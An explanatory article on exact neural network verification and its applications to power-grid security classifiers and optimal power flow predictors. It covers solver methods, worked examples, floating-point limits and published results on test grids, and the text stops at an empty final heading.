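# Applications of exact neural network verification outside aviation

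## What does an exact neural network verifier decide, and what counts as an application?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. Engineers ordinarily judge a network by counting its mistakes on a finite set of examples held back from training. A verifier instead checks whether the network meets a stated condition over a continuous range of inputs. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that the network meets the condition at every point in the range or returns a point where the network breaks it.

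The method became known through aviation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that 42 of these networks never issue a "clear of conflict" advisory while an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

### Networks, properties and verifiers

A neural network is a function that maps numbers to numbers through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a set non-linear function to the result. This function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Training sets the weights and constants, and verification starts once they are fixed.

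A ReLU has two straight pieces, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and the network is a linear function within each one. The exact methods described below all use this structure. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) notes that convolutions and max pooling, which are standard in image networks, preserve it. A network that uses smooth functions such as the sigmoid is not piecewise linear.

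A property consists of a range of inputs and a condition on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as an implication: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) must hold, where f is the network. A counterexample is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. A person has to choose P and Q, and a proof is only as useful as the property they chose.

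A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it reports as proved every property that holds. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program is complete if it only searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none, even though this doesn't prove the property. An exact verifier, which the literature usually calls "complete", is both sound and complete. A sound but incomplete method also gives valid proofs, but it may answer "unknown" about a property that holds.

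In practice the distinction is less sharp, because verifiers run under time limits. Researchers give a verifier one network, one property and one time limit, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) together call an instance in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If the time runs out, an exact verifier has no answer either, but it can resolve more instances when given more time, according to Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

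### A network with two ReLUs

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The property to prove is y ≤ 3.

The method that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which pushes the input range through the layers. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for x1 − x2 and h2. Adding the two ranges gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4, which is true but too loose to decide the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent. They cannot both equal 2 on the same input, because h1 reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1 and h2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1.

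Case analysis gives the exact maximum of y. Each of the two ReLUs is either on or off, so there are four cases, and in each one y is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum is therefore 2, so the property holds with a margin of 1. If the property were y ≤ 1.5, the same table would contain a counterexample, x1 = x2 = 1, where y = 2.

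### How the solvers organise the cases

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. A MILP verifier gives every undecided ReLU a 0/1 variable that selects the "off" or the "on" piece, and then maximises y. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which leaves a linear program. In this relaxation, each ReLU's upper bound is a straight line. In the example, h1 is at most (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which proves the property before the solver has fixed any of the 0/1 variables. The relaxation is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5, so for that property the solver would have to start setting variables to 0 or 1.

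An SMT solver decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can all be true together. Here the formulas describe a counterexample: both inputs are in range, the network's equations hold, and y > 3. If no values satisfy all the formulas, the property holds. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, keeps a tentative value for every variable and temporarily allows these values to violate some constraints. It repairs the linear constraints, then the ReLUs, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs (five in their experiments) have not fixed it. Marabou, the tool that appears most often in the applications, is a later verifier of the same family.

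Branch and bound splits a problem into parts, computes a bound for each part, discards the parts whose bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. In the example, with plain interval bounds, y is at most 2 when h1 is off, so that branch is finished. When h1 is on, the interval bound is still 4, so h2 needs a split as well. Both of the resulting cases have a maximum of 2, which makes three final cases instead of four. Splitting the inputs is even quicker here. If the range of x2 is cut at zero, one of the two ReLUs can reach only 1 in each half, so a single cut proves y ≤ 3. Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting was highly effective on small problems with few inputs, and that splitting on ReLUs worked better for convolutional networks with many inputs.

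They also showed that Reluplex and another SMT-based verifier, Planet, are special cases of branch and bound. MILP solvers also use branch and bound internally. The three approaches are therefore versions of one procedure that differ in how they bound and split, and current tools combine them. For example, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors and adds a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

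### Why the cost can explode

With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes the corresponding hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time depends on the number of inputs.

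The method is workable in practice because it only has to split undecided ReLUs. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input stays on one side of zero over the whole range, that ReLU needs no split. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Two of these had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. A check took 3.5 seconds on the one with an average of 121 undecided ReLUs, and 136 seconds on the one with 546. A check on a network ten times as large, with 48,064 ReLUs, took 46 seconds because only 312 were undecided. Solving time also fell when the bounds ruled out more of the other digits from the start.

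A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The training method matters as much, and so does the width of the input range, because a wider range leaves more ReLUs undecided.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round during a calculation. Szász and colleagues show that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and as 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They also show that the result can depend on the order of operations. With 64 bits and rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

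Rounding can make the verifier's own results wrong. Katz and colleagues used floating point for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but said that this did not guarantee soundness. Even a verifier with exact arithmetic would prove something about the ideal function, while the product runs a rounded version of it. Szász and colleagues exploited this difference by building networks with hidden switches that react to the precision or the order of the additions. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what these networks did when executed. Such differences can also arise without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but does in a 32-bit implementation.

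How much rounding error should worry a user depends mostly on the margin by which the proof holds. In the two-ReLU example, the output stays a full unit below the limit, so rounding in the seventh digit will not push it over. Rounding is a greater concern when the margin is very small or when the user does not trust the network's supplier. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as one solution, since it lets designers bound the rounding error.

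Counterexamples are more reliable than proofs because anyone can check one by running the network on the input, though some cases are borderline. The competition organisers re-run every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and since 2026 they have kept a separate class for those that violate the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A counterexample in this class cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on inputs very close to the boundary may still depend on how the network is run.

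### The properties that recur

Local robustness, the most common property, requires that the output stay the same, or nearly so, for every input within a small distance ε of a given input. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, give the example of a power grid. If the operator knows that the grid is safe everywhere within ε of its present operating point, the network should classify all those states as safe. A proof of local robustness covers only the inputs within that distance. Cordeiro and colleagues say such properties are popular because there is no mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use, so people use small regions around the examples they have.

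An output range property bounds the output for every input in a region, as y ≤ 3 did above. It suits networks that return a quantity, such as a flow or a dose. The exact maximum is often more useful to an engineer than a yes-or-no answer.

Monotonicity requires that the output never fall when a particular input rises. In the example, y is monotone in x1 but not in x2, because with x1 = 0 the output equals |x2|, which drops from 1 to 0 as x2 goes from −1 to 0. A direct check compares two runs of the network, so the verifier works on two copies, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues used the same construction to compare any two nearby inputs anywhere in the input space, but succeeded only on small networks.

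Properties about behaviour over several steps concern policies, which are networks that map a system's observations to its next action. Each action changes the next observation, so the network and system form a closed loop. To prove that a robot does not hit a wall within k steps, the verifier chains k copies of the network with a model of the robot between them. If each copy has n undecided ReLUs, the worst-case number of cases to check grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ. Errors in the robot model can also make the proof invalid for the real robot. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that applies the same network several times, but Ladner and colleagues report that its new version can.

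### What counts as an application

A verification study is an application if the network does a job that people in some field want done, and the property means something to them. The digit classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues fall outside, useful as they are for measuring solvers. A study that falls inside may still have changed nothing in the world, so it matters how far the result travelled. There are four levels of use:

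- Experiment only: researchers verified a network and published the result, and nobody built or altered anything because of it.
- Network rejected or retrained: the result led somebody to discard the network or to train it again, for instance on the counterexamples.
- Hardware prototype: the verified network ran on physical equipment, such as a robot in a laboratory.
- Decision to put a product into service: the people responsible for a product relied on the result when they decided whether to release it.

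The level depends on what someone documented doing, not on what they intended to do. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample in one of their aircraft networks and wrote that retraining would address it, which falls short of the second level. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained a network on the counterexamples they had found, and its accuracy and robustness both improved. That reaches the second level, although the grid was a nine-bus test system, a small standard model that no utility operates. Reaching a higher level does not imply reaching the lower ones. For example, a verified network can control a real robot even if verification led to no change in its weights.

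## What has been proved about networks that judge whether a power grid is secure?

A power grid operator has to know whether the grid will keep working if a component fails. An operating point is the state of the grid at one moment, mainly how much each generator produces and each customer area consumes. It is N-1 secure if the loss of any single component, such as a transmission line, leaves everything else within its limits. US regulations require grids to remain stable after every such loss, according to Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) in *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*. An overloaded line can switch off automatically, which shifts its power onto other lines, which can then overload too. Such a cascade can end in a blackout.

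A secure grid must also have small-signal stability, which means that oscillations die out after a small disturbance. To check this, engineers linearise the grid's equations of motion around an operating point and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The grid is stable in this sense if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

These checks take time because the operator has to repeat them for every possible failure, and uncertain wind and solar output adds more operating points to check. Checking pairs of failures takes even longer, since a grid with 200 lines has 19,900 pairs. Researchers therefore train networks to label operating points "safe" or "unsafe", so that only doubtful cases need the full calculation. On a small test grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found that the network took 0.00007 seconds per operating point, about 3,000 times faster than the conventional calculation,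 which took 0.22 seconds. A false "safe" is the more serious error because it can leave the operator unprepared for a failure that brings the grid down, while a false "unsafe" leads to some expense or extra work.

### From network to optimisation problem

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used MILP to find where such a network changes its label. Their networks have two outputs, y1 for "safe" and y2 for "unsafe", and the label is that of the larger output, with ties counted as "unsafe".

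They replace each ReLU with four linear constraints. Let ẑ be the ReLU's input, z its output, l and u a lower and an upper bound on ẑ, and r a variable that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ ẑ, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·r, z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − r).

If r = 0, the second and third constraints force z to be 0, and the first then requires ẑ ≤ 0. If r = 1, the first and fourth force z to equal ẑ, and the second then requires ẑ ≥ 0. So the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, as long as l and u are valid bounds.

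Loose bounds still give the right answer, but they can make it slower to find because they weaken the relaxation in which r may be a fraction. For example, when ẑ = 0, the true output z is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow z to be as large as 1 with bounds of −2 and 2, and as large as 50 with bounds of −100 and 100. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tighten the bounds by interval arithmetic, starting from the full range of every input.

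To check an operating point that the network labels safe, they minimise y1 − y2 over all inputs within distance ε of it. They scale every input to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 1% lets each generator's output vary by 1% of its full range in either direction, independently of the others. If the minimum is positive, the network labels every input within that distance safe. Otherwise the solver returns an input that the network labels unsafe. For a point labelled unsafe, they minimise y2 − y1 instead.

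They also reverse the problem by minimising ε while requiring the label to change. The minimum is the distance to the nearest input with the other label, so every closer input has the original one. An operator could learn this way that the network labels a state safe whenever one generator produces 50 to 100 MW and another 30 to 80 MW. The box formed by these ranges stops growing when it meets a label change in any direction, even if it could extend much further in others.

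Repeating the first check over a whole dataset gives the adversarial accuracy, which is the share of samples that the network labels correctly and whose label stays the same throughout the box. At ε = 0, this is the ordinary accuracy.

### Results on the test grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis ran four case studies on standard test grids. Engineers measure a grid's size by its number of buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. Two studies use the DC approximation, which ignores losses and reactive power and treats voltages as fixed, making the equations linear. The other two use the full AC equations. The table describes the networks after 80% of their weights were removed.

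| Test grid | Security criterion | Inputs | ReLUs | Test accuracy | Unsafe test states labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | N-1, DC | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 15 of 1,174 |
| 162-bus | N-1, DC | 17 | 400 | 99.4% | 11 of 1,493 |
| 14-bus | N-1, AC, and small-signal stability | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | 0 of 1,485 |
| 162-bus | N-1, AC, with uncertain supply and demand | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 609 of 13,944 |

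The accuracy on the 14-bus grid is less impressive than it looks because only 15 of the 1,500 test states were safe. A network that always answered "unsafe" would be 99.0% accurate.

In these tests, all run on a laptop, removing weights made the biggest difference to solving time. The method sets the smallest weights to zero, retrains the network and repeats both steps until only 20% of the weights remain. On the 9-bus grid, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, while the average time to find a region around an operating point fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. A harder query, finding how far the "safe" label extends from the state with all generation and load at their minimum, took 473 seconds on the full network and 2.1 on the thinned one. On the 162-bus grid, the solver had no answer for the full 400-ReLU network after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds on the thinned one.

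Bound tightening was less dependable. It cut the time for one 9-bus query on the full network from 6.5 to 3.7 seconds, but it lengthened the 473-second query to 818 seconds and the 22-second one to 30. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis still found that using both techniques together was fastest in most cases.

The choice of input range also changed the answers. In these models one generator, called the slack, makes up any difference between supply and demand. Its output isn't an input to the neural network but depends on the inputs, and some input combinations would push the generator beyond its limits. When the researchers computed the most wind power that the full 9-bus network would classify as safe, they got 97.4% of the wind farm's capacity, against a true maximum of 92.5%. The solver had found a state with maximum wind and almost no demand, in which the slack generator would have to absorb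 the surplus. Once they added a constraint for the power balance, the answer was 90.3%.

One test on the 162-bus grid, under the DC criterion, measured the distance from zero generation to the nearest state that the network labels safe. An ordinary optimisation of the grid model found the nearest safe state at 66.2%. For the network, the distance was 59.4% without the power balance and 65.2% with it. The second figure is close to the grid model's, but the remaining error is on the dangerous side, because the network labels a state safe that is nearer to zero generation than any safe state in the grid model.

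Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then retrained the 9-bus network. They searched around the 8,500 training states, found 1,152 inputs where the label changed wrongly, and added these to the training data with the correct labels. Accuracy on the untouched test set rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test states with a wrong label change nearby fell from 1.3% to 0.7% at ε = 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% at ε = 10%. The gains are clear, but the grid is very small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on exact verification. Adding 1,152 examples close to the boundary might have helped however the researchers found them.

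### When a changed label is correct

A small change in a power grid's operating point can change its true label, whereas researchers in image recognition usually assume that a tiny change to a picture does not. If an operating point lies just inside the security limit, a small increase in one generator's output can make the grid insecure, and a good network should then change its label. A solver that finds a changed label may therefore have found either a mistake by the network or the real security boundary.

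Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis check whether each label change is an error by running the conventional security calculation on the input that the solver returns. On the 14-bus grid, a shift of 0.5% changed one label from "safe" to "unsafe" although the grid was still secure, and two more such cases appeared at 1%. All three errors were on the cautious side. The results were much worse in the AC study on the 162-bus grid, where shifts around 4.2% of test states produced wrong label changes at ε = 0.1%, rising to 31.6% at ε = 1%. The network had already misclassified another 9.5% of test states without any shift. Many other label changes on this grid were correct.

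The simulation doesn't remove the difficulty completely. The solver returns only the input with the most extreme output in each box. Even if the grid really is insecure at that input, the box may contain other inputs with wrong labels, so the reported share of wrong changes is a minimum. A sample can also count as robust when the network is wrong on part of its box, which happens if the true boundary runs through the box but the network's label stays the same throughout. Local robustness is thus an awkward property for a security classifier, since the operator wants to know whether the network ever labels an insecure state safe.

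Christianson and colleagues prove that their networks never label an insecure state safe under the DC criterion. The networks are input-convex, which means that most of their weights must not be negative, so that the output is a convex function of the inputs. The states that such a network labels safe form a convex set, as do the states that are actually safe under the DC approximation. Each line limit, for each combination of failures, has the form a·x ≤ b, where x is the vector of power injections at the buses. The researchers maximise a·x over all the states that the network labels safe. If the maximum is at most b for every limit, the network never labels an insecure state safe. If any maximum exceeds b, the maximising state is a counterexample. These problems are convex, so the solver doesn't have to split them into cases.

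They can also repair a network that fails. If the worst violation puts a·x at 1.25 times its limit b, shrinking the network's safe region by a factor of 1.25 in every direction removes all the violations. With 26 inputs, doing this after training would reduce the region's volume by a factor of about 330. Christianson and colleagues therefore compute the scaling during training, so that the network's region fits the true one after shrinking. On a 39-bus test grid with pairs of line failures, they report no false "safe" labels, false alarms on 2–5% of secure states, and screening 10 to 20 times faster. The guarantee covers line limits in the DC approximation. It excludes failures that split the grid in two and those that nearly always cause an overload, which the researchers say operators should handle separately.

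### Stability and larger grids

No such shortcut exists for stability, because the true boundary has no simple formula and comes from simulation. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) used a model of the North Sea Wind Power Hub, a proposed offshore grid that would send wind power to the mainland. Their network predicts the worst-case damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die away, after the loss of any one turbine. The ratio should stay above 3%. The network has only four inputs (two power settings and two control settings), but the grid model has 164 state variables.

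Because each simulation takes a lot of computation, they tried using proofs to decide where to simulate next. They interrupted training and solved the largest-region problem from the corners of the input space to find boxes where the predicted ratio stayed clearly on one side of 3%. They then drew 200 new training points from outside these boxes. The boxes covered only 40–50% of the space, so many of the new points still lay far from the stability boundary. Running the half-trained network on a million random inputs and simulating 200 of those with predictions close to 3% took less computation and worked better. This weakens the case for using exact verification to choose training data, at least in this form.

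The same study gives a stronger reason to use exact verification as a final check. Stiasny and colleagues estimated the size of a region by sampling and compared the result with the exact answer. Sampling overestimates the region whenever it misses the nearest label change. In one run, a single sample, at around the 1,100th, removed most of the overestimate. Another run needed several hundred thousand samples to get equally close, and the user could not have told from the samples which run to trust.

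Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, moved to a synthetic 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid. Their subject is transient stability: whether the generators stay in step after a large fault. They verified a five-layer classifier with α,β-CROWN, which first looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries bound propagation, and splits cases only if both fail. For 1,000 random operating points, with each input free to vary by up to 5%, the results were:

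- The gradient search found a changed label for 63.4% of points.
- Bound propagation alone proved that the label stayed the same for 29.7%.
- Branch and bound proved another 6.5%.
- The remaining 0.4% stayed unresolved.

Verification took 0.196 seconds on average, which is fast enough to use in planning generator output, and Su and Zhao tried this too. The cheapest plan cost $19,035.60, but the gradient search found that forecast errors within the expected range could change its label. They raised the required stability margin and planned again, repeating this until the verifier proved that the label was "stable" throughout that range. The final plan moved 25.53 MW from one generator to another and cost $22.20 more.

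This is the only study of the group in which a proof changed what the grid would do, although only in simulation. The proof is about the classifier, which can be wrong. A second network estimates the stability index that sets the margin, with an average error of 1.86 points, and the final plan raised that index by only 2.0 points. The evidence about the grid itself comes from simulating random cases, where Su and Zhao found two unstable cases among several hundred for the first plan and none for the final one.

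Another approach includes the grid's physics in the property being verified. Huang, Gao and Xie (2020), in *Transient Stability Assessment of Networked Microgrids Using Neural Lyapunov Methods*, studied small local grids connected to one another. Their network represents a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is positive away from the equilibrium and falls along every path the system can take. If such a function exists on a region, the researchers can use it to derive a set of disturbances after which the system returns to equilibrium. An SMT solver called dReal searches for states where the network violates the Lyapunov conditions, and each one it finds goes into the training data. The formula it checks contains the grid's differential equations, so finding a counterexample requires no separate simulation. The search leaves out a small zone around the equilibrium to avoid numerical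 trouble, and an eigenvalue calculation checks stability there.

Power engineers also use the word "verification" for weaker checks. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), a learned stability criterion passes if a large random sample contains no counterexample. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) describes a check on a grid of points, with a safety margin for the gaps between them. The margin depends on an estimate of how fast the function can change, so the result is a proof only if that estimate is high enough. Network size is one reason to use weaker checks. According to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), exact methods are typically limited to moderately sized networks with linear constraints, and to checks after training.

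The highest level of use in this field is the second, retraining. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, and also Stiasny and colleagues, retrained their networks with added points from outside the proved regions. Christianson and colleagues went further by building the check into training. All of them worked with simulated data, and Stiasny and colleagues wrote in 2022 that machine learning had "not yet proven ready to be widely adopted in power systems".

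## How large can the errors of networks that predict power flows become?

Many neural networks in power engineering predict quantities, such as how many megawatts each generator should produce, rather than labels. These predictions are nearly always slightly wrong, so an operator needs to know how large the errors can get.

### Choosing generator outputs at least cost

Grid operators and electricity markets set generator outputs by solving an optimisation problem called optimal power flow (OPF). The solution meets demand at the lowest cost while keeping every generator and line within its limits. Suppose a town needs d megawatts. A cheap power station can reach it only over a line that carries at most 100 MW, and an expensive station is in the town. The cheap station should meet demand up to 100 MW, and the expensive one should supply the rest.

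The cheap station's best output is min(d, 100), which equals d − max(0, d − 100), so a network with one ReLU can reproduce it exactly. Larger grids are similar under the DC approximation, because OPF is then a linear program and the best outputs are a piecewise linear function of the loads. The full AC form is harder. Power is voltage times current, and current depends on voltage, so the equations contain products of voltages. These products make the problem non-convex, and a solver may return a solution that is only locally optimal.

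Operators have to solve OPF for many scenarios in a short time, so researchers train networks on solved examples to predict the generator outputs from the loads. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* reports that such networks are between 40 and about 60,000 times faster than a conventional AC solver, depending on the grid and the type of network. However, because the network only imitates the solver's answers, it can break limits that the solver has to satisfy. If the one-ReLU network had learned 104 instead of 100, it would overload the line by 4 MW whenever demand was 104 MW or more.

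### The worst case under the DC approximation

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, turned verification into a search for the largest such overload. Let p be the vector of loads, D the range of loads to be covered and f the network. They solve

maximise ν(p, f(p)) over all p in D,

where ν is the largest amount by which any generator exceeds its limits, or zero if none does. A second problem does the same for lines. Each becomes a MILP, with the ReLUs encoded as in the security classifiers and a few more 0/1 variables to pick out the worst limit. If the maximum is zero, no load in the range causes a violation. Otherwise the solver returns the size of the worst violation and the loads that produce it. A solver that stops early still gives two numbers: the largest violation it has found, and an upper bound that the true maximum cannot exceed. The result is exact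 when the gap between them closes.

The networks had three layers of 50 ReLUs, with 80% of the weights set to zero. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Venzke and colleagues drew 100,000 random load patterns for training and testing, and compared the worst violation among them all with the MILP result. The figures are in megawatts and are averages over five networks per grid.

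| Test grid | Generators: worst sample | Generators: MILP maximum | Lines: worst sample | Lines: MILP maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30-bus | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39-bus | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57-bus | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118-bus | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162-bus | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300-bus | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

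The usual test statistics were a poor guide to the worst case. On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation in each test sample averaged 8 MW, while the maximum found by the MILP was 23.5% of the grid's maximum load. On a laptop, it took an average of only 3.4 minutes to tighten the ReLU bounds and 1.4 minutes to solve both MILPs.

Sampling misses these cases because they lie at the edge of the load range. If the 118-bus grid's 99 loads were equally large and independent, the total load would stay between about 75% and 85% of the maximum in nearly all of 100,000 samples, although it can range from 60% to 100%. Errors in the other outputs also add up at the slack generator. The worst generator violation occurred there in 18 of the 35 networks, and the worst line violation was on a line connected to it in 24.

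Some of these load patterns may never occur, since real loads tend to rise and fall together with the weather and the time of day. The method accepts any linear restriction on the loads, but the tests let each load vary independently within its range. Venzke and colleagues suggest training a network on a wider range of loads than it will be used on. On three of the grids, checking only loads between 68% and 92% cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth. On the 118-bus grid, that could still leave a violation of nearly 200 MW.

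They also compared the networks with the true optimum by adding the conditions that define an optimal solution to the MILP. On the 118-bus grid, the worst extra cost was 1.6%, compared with 0.2% in the samples. Computing this and the largest distance from the optimal outputs took 25.6 minutes. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver did not close the MILP gap within three hours.

Venzke and colleagues call their guarantees exact, but one shortcut weakens them. If a ReLU was on in every sample, or off in every sample, they fixed it in that state in the MILP and dropped its 0/1 variable, which removed 56.5% of the variables. A ReLU that is on in 100,000 random samples may still switch off near the edge of the range, where the worst cases are. Running the network can still confirm a reported violation. But the claim that no worse violation exists, including the proof that no line overloads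 on the 57-bus grid, depends on the fixed ReLUs never switching, which samples cannot establish.

### Larger networks on graphics processors

Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, checked a much larger DC network, with 1,000 ReLUs, on a 300-bus grid. They tested whether any load within 25% of its nominal value could push any of 68 generators above its upper limit. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound a single number, so the researchers added layers to the network that compute the smallest of the 68 margins. They used the identity min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y), which needs one ReLU per comparison and loses no precision.

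With the generator limits at their nominal values, α,β-CROWN found a violation in 5.7 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, took 35 seconds on the MILP version. The property held only when the researchers raised the limits by 20%. α,β-CROWN proved this in 18 seconds, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. The machine had an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, which α,β-CROWN uses but Gurobi's algorithms largely cannot, so the difference in speed reflects hardware as well as method. Still, the result shows that exact checks are possible on DC networks several times larger than those of Venzke and colleagues.

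Line limits after the loss of a line were harder to include because checking them requires the grid's flow equations, which α,β-CROWN could not accept. Chevalier and colleagues derived a method for adding such linear constraints, but they tried it only on a 4-bus grid with a network of four ReLUs, and without case splitting. The property held in all six of their tests, but the bound was tight enough to prove it in only two.

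### Why the AC equations are harder

Once a MILP solver has fixed all its 0/1 variables, a linear program remains, which it can solve quickly and exactly. With the AC equations, products of voltages also remain, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). The solver then also has to split the voltage ranges to be sure of the maximum. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier study in which the solver could not determine the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

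Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis therefore stepped back from OPF to a simpler task. Their networks receive the voltages at all buses and predict the resulting power injections, line currents and voltage magnitudes. The correct answer for each output is a known quadratic formula, so the worst error is

maximise xᵀMx − f(x),

where x holds the voltages, M is a matrix of grid constants and f(x) is the network's prediction. A second problem with the sign reversed covers errors in the other direction.

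Sequential Targeted Tightening (STT) first turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle without splitting cases. It replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, which makes the objective linear, and keeps only part of the requirement that the new variables equal those products. It does the same for the 0/1 variables of the ReLUs. The semidefinite program's maximum can't be lower than the true one, because every solution of the original problem is still allowed.

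Without further constraints, this relaxation is often useless. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and X stands for x². The relaxation requires X ≥ x² but sets no upper limit on X, so the maximum of X is infinite. Multiplying constraints together fixes this. Since 1 − x and 1 + x are both at least 0, so is their product, 1 − x². Replacing x² with X gives X ≤ 1, which is the correct maximum. Optimisation researchers call constraints derived this way Sherali-Adams cuts.

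Each product of two constraints gives a cut, so the 398 constraints for one output on the 14-bus grid give 158,404 cuts, too many to use at once. STT solves the problem with a few cuts, adds the unused ones that the solution violates most, and solves it again. In one example, four rounds of eight cuts were enough to make about 2,500 others hold as well. Each round lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, and the bound never falls below the true maximum.

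In the main tests, the researchers ran ten rounds and then gave Gurobi the same time on the original MIQP. They tested the five most connected buses in each grid and let loads vary by 50%. The ratios below divide Gurobi's upper bound by STT's, so a ratio above 1 means STT's bound is tighter.

| Test grid | ReLUs | Average time | Active power: mean ratio (range) | Reactive power: mean ratio (range) |
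|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 25 | 12 s | 10.1 (0.98–24.0) | 8.5 (1.5–13.2) |
| 57-bus | 50 | 5 min | 3.7 (0.29–8.0) | 2.1 (0.37–6.5) |
| 118-bus | 75 | 13 min | 2.2 (0.48–5.9) | 0.91 (0.4–1.8) |
| 200-bus | 100 | 40 min | 949 (5.4–1,880) | 273 (1.8–617) |

These ratios compare two upper bounds, so they don't show how far either is from the true maximum. The ratios for the 200-bus grid are probably huge because Gurobi had made little progress. The true maximum is known in one test of the error in a squared voltage on the 57-bus grid, and STT's bound came within 5% of it. But the quadratic part of that problem happened to be convex, and Gurobi found the exact answer almost a hundred times faster than STT found its bound.

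STT is thus sound but incomplete. If its bound exceeds the error an operator can accept, the network's true worst-case error may still be acceptable. Its soundness also depends on the accuracy of the semidefinite solver, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis name numerical sensitivity as their greatest difficulty. They had to loosen the solver's tolerances and still had convergence problems in several tests. They describe how to extend STT to networks that solve OPF, but did not test it on one.

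### Training against the worst case

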